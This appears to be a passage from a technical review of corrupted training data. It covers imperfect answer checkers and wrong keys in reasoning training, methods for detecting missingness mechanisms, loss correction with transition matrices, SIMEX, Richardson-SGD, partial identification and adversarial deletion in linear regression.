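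Ordinary checkers sometimes reject right answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Those that compare a maths answer with a key mostly make the first mistake, for example by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. In the same study, repairing such mistakes raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. Tests for programs more often accept wrong answers, because a few tests can't cover every case. In a study of one such set of tests, the gaps raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and the number of wrong passes did not grow over 800 steps.

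The effect of wrong answer keys is harder to judge. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. But 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, so the 9.8-point drop understates the effect of a completely wrong key.

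A similar experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the most common wrong answer among 96 attempts at each problem as the wrong answer key. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answer keys were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards during training but did poorly on new problems, which suggests that they had memorized the wrong answers.

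## Detecting and correcting corruption that depends on the data

In the arithmetic experiments with faulty rewards, the researchers knew which rewards were wrong, but most organisations have only the corrupted record. To correct it, they usually need to know how the errors arose, which they can only partly learn from the record.

### Predicting where the errors are

MechDetect, the method by Jung and colleagues, tries to identify the mechanism behind the errors in one column of a table. It needs an error mask, which marks the wrong or missing cells, and the column's true values. It then trains boosted decision trees to predict the mask in three ways:

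- The "complete" task uses all columns, including the affected one.
- The "excluded" task uses all columns except the affected one.
- The "shuffled" task uses all columns but puts the mask in random order, so there is nothing to learn.

Each task produces ten AUC scores from ten splits of the data, and a statistical test compares the scores between tasks. If the complete task does no better than the shuffled one, MechDetect labels the errors "completely at random". If the complete task beats the shuffled task but not the excluded one, the errors depend on the other columns, and MechDetect labels them "at random" (MAR for missing values). If the complete task beats both, the errors depend on the column's own values, and MechDetect labels them "not at random" (MNAR).

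Suppose half of a bank's applicants have high incomes. Of these, 40% leave the income field blank, compared with 10% of low earners. The bank later learns everyone's income, and the only other column is housing. The scores depend on how often housing matches income, in the sense that high earners own and low earners rent:

| Housing matches income for | Complete | Excluded | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
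| 50% of applicants (no relationship) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% of applicants | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| All applicants | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the first row, MechDetect would easily detect that income matters. In the second, it could miss the small difference and report MAR. In the last row, it would certainly report MAR, which is correct by Rubin's definition because housing then accounts for the gaps completely. Correlated columns are therefore a problem mainly when the correlation is strong but imperfect.

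Jung and colleagues tested the method on 101 complete datasets after deleting 10% to 90% of the values in a column. It identified the mechanism correctly 89% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. The table shows its median accuracy with half the values deleted, and its approximate median accuracy when it could learn only from the incomplete dataset.

| True mechanism | True values available | Only the table with gaps |
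|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 95% | 0% |
| MAR | 100% | 65% |
| MNAR | 86% | 100% |

The method fails without the true values because a classifier can use an empty income cell to predict that the income is missing. It therefore gets a near-perfect score on the complete task even when the gaps are random. Since the method also finds a dependence where there is none, its 100% for MNAR (missing not at random) data doesn't show that it can detect a real one.

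MechDetect is thus most useful to someone who has checked part of the data, as the hospitals with paired blood samples did. Such a check supplies both the mask and the true values, for wrong numbers as well as for gaps, but Jung and colleagues tested MechDetect only on gaps.

### Two explanations for one record

The need for true values is not peculiar to MechDetect. Suppose a bank always records housing but often lacks the income category:

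| | Low income | High income | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Owners | 100 | 300 | 200 |

Perhaps 37.5% of renters and 33% of owners leave the field blank regardless of income. The gaps are then MAR, the missing incomes in each group divide in the same proportions as the recorded ones, and 53% of all applicants are high earners. Or perhaps only high earners leave the field blank, in which case the gaps are MNAR and 70% of all applicants are high earners. Both explanations predict exactly this table, as in the song ratings example.

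Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this is always possible. For every MNAR model that someone fits to incomplete data, there is a MAR model that fits the recorded data equally well. The reason is visible when one splits the probability of a complete case into three factors:

P(gaps) × P(recorded values | gaps) × P(missing values | recorded values, gaps)

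The data can be used to estimate only the first two factors. An analyst can replace the third without changing the fit, and one such replacement gives a model in which the missing values are MAR. A good fit is therefore evidence for an MNAR model only if the analyst already has reason to believe in that type of model.

The paper's example is a survey of 2,074 Slovenians a month before their plebiscite on independence. Staying at home counted as a "no", so the aim was to estimate the share who would both attend and vote "yes". Many people answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74% to 89%, and even some models that fit the recorded answers perfectly gave widely different predictions for the missing ones. The missing-at-random (MAR) counterparts of all nine gave about 89%, close to the actual result of 88.5%.

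Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using MAR as the main analysis. The closeness to the vote is evidence for that choice, although it comes from a single survey. The agreement among the MAR versions does not add to that evidence. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, point out that at most one MAR explanation fits any distribution of recorded data, as long as every kind of person has some chance of a complete row. All methods that assume only MAR therefore approach the same answer as the data grow, even when the assumption is false.

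A stricter version of MAR has testable consequences. It requires that, among people with the same values in the fully recorded columns, which entries are missing is unrelated to the values in the incomplete columns. Suppose age and income are sometimes blank but housing status is always recorded. Among renters whose income is recorded, those who left their age blank should earn the same on average as those who gave it. If they don't, the strict version is false. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, such tests exist whenever at least two columns have gaps, but passing them never proves that the data are MAR. Rubin's own version has no such test.

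Analysts are left with their knowledge of how people or machines produced the gaps. Mathur and colleagues translate MAR into a condition on a causal diagram, whose arrows show what influences what, including what influences each gap. They also show that the common advice to include every available extra column when filling gaps can backfire. Suppose family wealth raises income, and distrust of the bank makes people skip the income question. Neither wealth nor distrust is recorded, and the two are unrelated, so the gaps are unrelated to income. But wealth makes people more likely to have a savings account at the bank, and distrust makes them less likely to, so distrustful account holders tend to be wealthier than other account holders. Including the savings account column in the analysis therefore creates a link between income and the gaps.

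Mathur and colleagues propose including only fully recorded columns that causally affect the values of interest or whether those values are missing. If any choice of extra columns makes the data MAR, this one does too, apart from some special cases. In a Swedish study of changes in sexual identity, their diagram implied that the analysis should leave out income, and including it had pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

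### Inverting a transition matrix

Co-Teaching and DivideMix filter out suspicious labels, and QuAIL holds back unreliable columns. Another group of methods uses knowledge of the errors to calculate what clean data would have shown. For labels, the knowledge takes the form of a transition matrix. Suppose a bank records 30% of its defaults as repaid and 10% of its repaid loans as defaults:

| True outcome | Recorded as defaulted | Recorded as repaid |
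|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Repaid | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If a share d of low earners truly default, the recorded share is r = 0.7d + 0.1(1 − d). Solving for d gives

d = (r − 0.1) / 0.6

A recorded default rate of 58% thus corresponds to a true rate of 80%. The 0.6 is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, the same factor J that determined how fast models learned from faulty rewards.

To train a model directly, the bank can put the inverse of the matrix into the loss:

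- loss for a recorded default = 1.5 × (loss if defaulted) − 0.5 × (loss if repaid)
- loss for a recorded repayment = 1.17 × (loss if repaid) − 0.17 × (loss if defaulted)

A true default is recorded as a default 70% of the time and as a repayment 30% of the time. The average corrected loss equals the loss for a default because the other terms cancel.

With the usual logarithmic loss, the minus signs leave the corrected loss with no lower limit. A model that predicts a recorded default with 99% probability has a corrected loss of −2.3, and at 99.99% the loss is −4.6. A network that can memorise its examples can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming absurdly confident. The inverse also magnifies errors when J is small. If both error rates are 45%, J is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the recorded share becomes ten points in the corrected share.

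Iacovissi and colleagues use a different inverse, which applies Bayes' rule to find the probability of each true label given the recorded one. Among low earners with a recorded repayment, 57% actually defaulted, so the corrected loss is 0.57 × (loss if defaulted) + 0.43 × (loss if repaid), which can't become negative. But calculating the 57% requires the true default rate of 80%, which is what the bank wanted to find out.

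Both inverses fail if the analyst applies one matrix to examples with different error rates. Iacovissi and colleagues give the example of predicting who will reoffend, where the available label is whether the police arrested the person again. Suppose half of Black people and half of white people in the data reoffend, but the police miss 10% of the Black reoffenders and 20% of the white ones. The recorded rates are then 45% and 40%. If the groups are equally large, the average miss rate is 15%, and correcting both groups with it gives 53% and 47%. The correction gets the overall rate right but leaves a false six-point difference between the groups. Using a separate matrix for each group gives 50% for both.

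Separate matrices work here because race is recorded and explains the whole difference in error rates. For photographs, nobody knows in advance which groups of images share an error rate. In CIFAR-100N, a single row of the matrix was clearly inadequate for about half the classes.

### Why input errors need more than a new loss

Iacovissi and colleagues include these cases in a general typology of corruption. They describe corruption as a rule that gives the probability of every possible record for each true input and label, and they classify each rule by what it changes and what the new value depends on.

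| New value depends on | The input changes | The label changes |
|---|---|---|
| True input only | An oximeter overstates low saturations | A clerk guesses the outcome from the income |
| True label only | A clerk enters a typical income for defaulters or for repayers | A branch marks 40% of its defaults as repaid |
| Both | A bank loses the incomes of low earners who defaulted | The police miss more white reoffenders than Black ones |

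Input and label errors can also occur together, which gives seven basic combinations. The paper proves that these can turn any true distribution of data into any recorded one. Selection bias does not fit naturally into this scheme, because it drops rows rather than changing their contents.

The typology matters because wrong labels and wrong inputs have different consequences. Training on wrong labels is equivalent to training on correct labels with a different loss and the same set of models to choose from, in the sense that the best achievable score is the same. With wrong inputs, the equivalent clean problem has both a different loss and a different set of models.

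With 20% of the income categories flipped in the thousand loans from the background section, the rule "predict default for low earners" can use only the recorded category. It therefore predicts default for 80% of the true low earners and 20% of the true high earners. No rule based on the recorded category can fully separate the true low earners from the true high earners, and changing the penalty for mistakes doesn't restore the original rule.

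A correction that aims at the true relationship must therefore consider what each input might have been. The flipped record contains 160 people recorded as low earners who repaid, of whom 80 really had low incomes and 80 had high ones. The right loss for each of these rows is the average of the losses for the model's low-earner and high-earner predictions. A classical loss correction can't produce this average because it uses only the prediction for the recorded input. This is the paper's negative result, and it holds even though the theory assumes the analyst knows the corruption exactly and has unlimited data.

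Input errors can still be corrected despite this result. If the bank knows that the flip rate is 20% for everyone and that 500 of its 1,000 borrowers defaulted, it can solve for L, the true number of low earners among the defaulters. The bank recorded 340 defaulters as low earners. This count must equal 0.8L + 0.2(500 − L), so L is 400.

### Adding noise to remove its effect

For numeric inputs, an analyst can correct a model without deriving a formula for the damage. Cook and Stefanski introduced simulation extrapolation (SIMEX) in 1994 for additive noise with a mean of zero and a known variance. The analyst adds several levels of extra noise to the data, refits the model at each level, fits a curve to the results, and extends it back to where the total noise would be zero. *Simulation-Extrapolation* (Stefanski and Cook, 1993) provides theoretical support for the procedure.

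In the oximeter example, the true slope was −2, and noise with the same variance as the true saturations flattened it to −1. Adding λ times as much noise again raises the total noise variance to (1 + λ) times the original. The slope formula then gives −2/(2 + λ):

| Extra noise (λ) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope | −1 | −0.67 | −0.5 |

The total noise is zero at λ = −1. No one can produce such data, but at that value the formula gives −2/(2 − 1) = −2, which is the true slope.

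The corrected slope depends on the choice of curve. A quadratic passes exactly through the three points in the table but reaches only −1.5 at λ = −1, so it recovers half of the lost slope. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that the right curve is known for simple linear regression but not for most other settings. The quadratic is still a practical choice, and *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026), a comparison of correction methods, uses it for curved relationships.

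The noise variance also has to be right. If the hospital assumes half the true variance, even the correct type of curve leads to −1.33. With many noisy inputs, the analyst must also know how their errors vary together. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* describes a study of weight gain in pregnancy with up to 18 error-prone inputs and an error-prone outcome, for which no SIMEX software was readily available.

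SIMEX works because the added noise resembles the noise already in the data. Adding random noise to oximeter readings would not imitate an error that grows as saturation falls, so extrapolating the trend back to zero error would give the wrong estimate.

### Adding gaps

Genans and Scornet (2026), in *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias*, apply the same idea to missing inputs. Their method, Richardson-SGD, changes stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for improving a model in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with the weights. Filling in missing values (imputation) biases the gradient, and when the missing rate p is small, the bias is roughly proportional to p. Better imputation reduces the bias, but the bias stays roughly proportional to p unless the imputation recovers the missing values perfectly.

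The method calculates the gradient once with the existing gaps and once after hiding more values, so that the missing rate rises from p to Cp. With C = 2, the corrected gradient is

2 × (gradient at rate p) − (gradient at rate 2p)

Suppose one component of the gradient should be 10 but comes out as 10 − 3p − 2p². At p = 0.1 it is 9.68, and at p = 0.2 it is 9.32. The corrected value is 2 × 9.68 − 9.32 = 10.04. The error falls from 0.32 to 0.04 because the terms proportional to p cancel and only the p² terms remain.

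To raise the share of missing values from 10% to 20%, the program hides one in nine of the visible values. It then imputes all the missing values to produce one version of the table, and restores the values it hid to produce the other. Both versions therefore have the same estimates in the original gaps.

The guarantee requires that the gaps are MCAR or depend only on columns that are always recorded. Given those columns, gaps in different columns must be independent of one another and of the outcome. These conditions exclude MNAR gaps. They also exclude some MAR gaps, such as those left when a bank loses its defaulters' incomes, because they depend on the outcome. The analyst must also know or estimate the missing rates, and the model is intended for new data with no gaps.

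In the theory, p is the square root of the sum of the squared missing rates, so it grows with the number of columns. With a hundred columns, each missing 10% of its values, p is 1, and replacing p by p² guarantees no improvement. The correction also makes each step noisier. With C = 2, the variance of the gradient can increase up to tenfold if both versions vary equally.

Genans and Scornet tested the method on artificial and real data from which they had deleted values, usually an average of 20%. Combining it with standard imputation methods improved several kinds of regression, and the gains were largest when the imputation was already accurate. The method still helped when they treated the gaps as MCAR even though the chance of a gap depended on recorded columns. The results are encouraging for these easier mechanisms but provide no evidence about value-dependent gaps.

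### Limits that need no assumption

An analyst who knows nothing about the corruption mechanism can still calculate the range of possible answers. Suppose 30% of the labels in a dataset are missing and 40% of the rest are positive. The recorded positives make up 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of all cases. The true share of positives is therefore between 28%, if every missing label is negative, and 58%, if every missing label is positive. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, starting in 1989.

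The range is always as wide as the share of missing labels, so collecting more data with the same share missing doesn't narrow it, but adding assumptions does. If positive cases are at least as likely as negative ones to go unlabelled, the true share is at least 40%, and the range becomes 40% to 58%. If instead the response rates of the two classes differ by a factor of at most 1.25, the odds rule from the song ratings narrows the original range to 35% to 45%. Inverse-propensity weighting gives a single number because it assumes the analyst knows the response rates exactly.

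A wide range can be enough for a decision. In the Slovenian survey, counting every "don't know" as a "no" gives 69%, and counting every one as a "yes" gives just over 90%. The nine models' estimates differed by up to 15 points, but even 69% is a clear majority. No assumption about the "don't know" answers could have changed that conclusion, though sampling error or changes of mind before the vote could have.

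The range of possible values is wider when unidentified labels are wrong than when the same number are missing. If 40% of labels are recorded as positive and up to 30% of all labels may be wrong, the true share of positives could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. If 30% of labels were missing instead, the range would be half as wide.

### Deleted and altered values in linear regression

In *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025) found that, in the worst case, the advantage of visible gaps does not grow when a model has many inputs. The analyst wants to estimate the weights of a linear model whose true inputs are independent and follow bell curves. An adversary sees the whole dataset and may damage up to a share η of the entries in each column. In one version, the adversary deletes entries, which is an extreme form of MNAR. In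 the other, the adversary replaces entries with any values, and the analyst doesn't know which ones.

The smallest error any method can guarantee is the same in both versions, up to a constant factor, for almost every combination of damage rate, noise and size of the weights. This error stays above zero no matter how much data the analyst has.

The proof that deletion is so harmful resembles the example of the two hospitals with unequal flip rates. The researchers take two models with very different weights and pair their datasets so that the datasets differ in as few cells as possible. The adversary deletes the cells that differ, which makes the two datasets identical, so no method can tell which model produced them. This works even if the adversary never deletes any outcomes.

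Under the theorem, deletion and alteration count as equally powerful even if their power differs by a constant factor, such as two. Suppose the data is a single column of labels, with 45% positive in one dataset and 55% in another. Deleting a tenth of the labels can leave both with 45% positive, 45% negative and 10% blank. Altering only a twentieth can make both half positive and half negative, so alteration is twice as powerful here.

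Methods can tolerate less damage as the number of inputs, d, grows. Once η reaches 7/√d, no method can guarantee a much smaller error than setting every weight to zero would give. With 10,000 inputs, that threshold is 7%. When an adversary instead damages whole rows, useful estimates remain possible until half the rows are bad. Damage spread across columns is harder to handle because it reaches more rows, as it did in the Car Evaluation table. With 100 inputs, altering 1% of each column can put an error in every row.

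For moderate damage, a simple method is close to the best possible. When the inputs are independent with variance 1, the average of the outcome times an input equals that input's weight. The analyst can estimate each average with a median or another statistic that resists extreme values. This method doesn't use the locations of the errors, and the theorem implies that knowing them wouldn't help any method do much better against this adversary.

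Knowing where ordinary errors are helps a great deal. An analyst can drop rows with completely random gaps and still get the right slope on average, but unmarked random numbers in the same places flatten the estimated slope.
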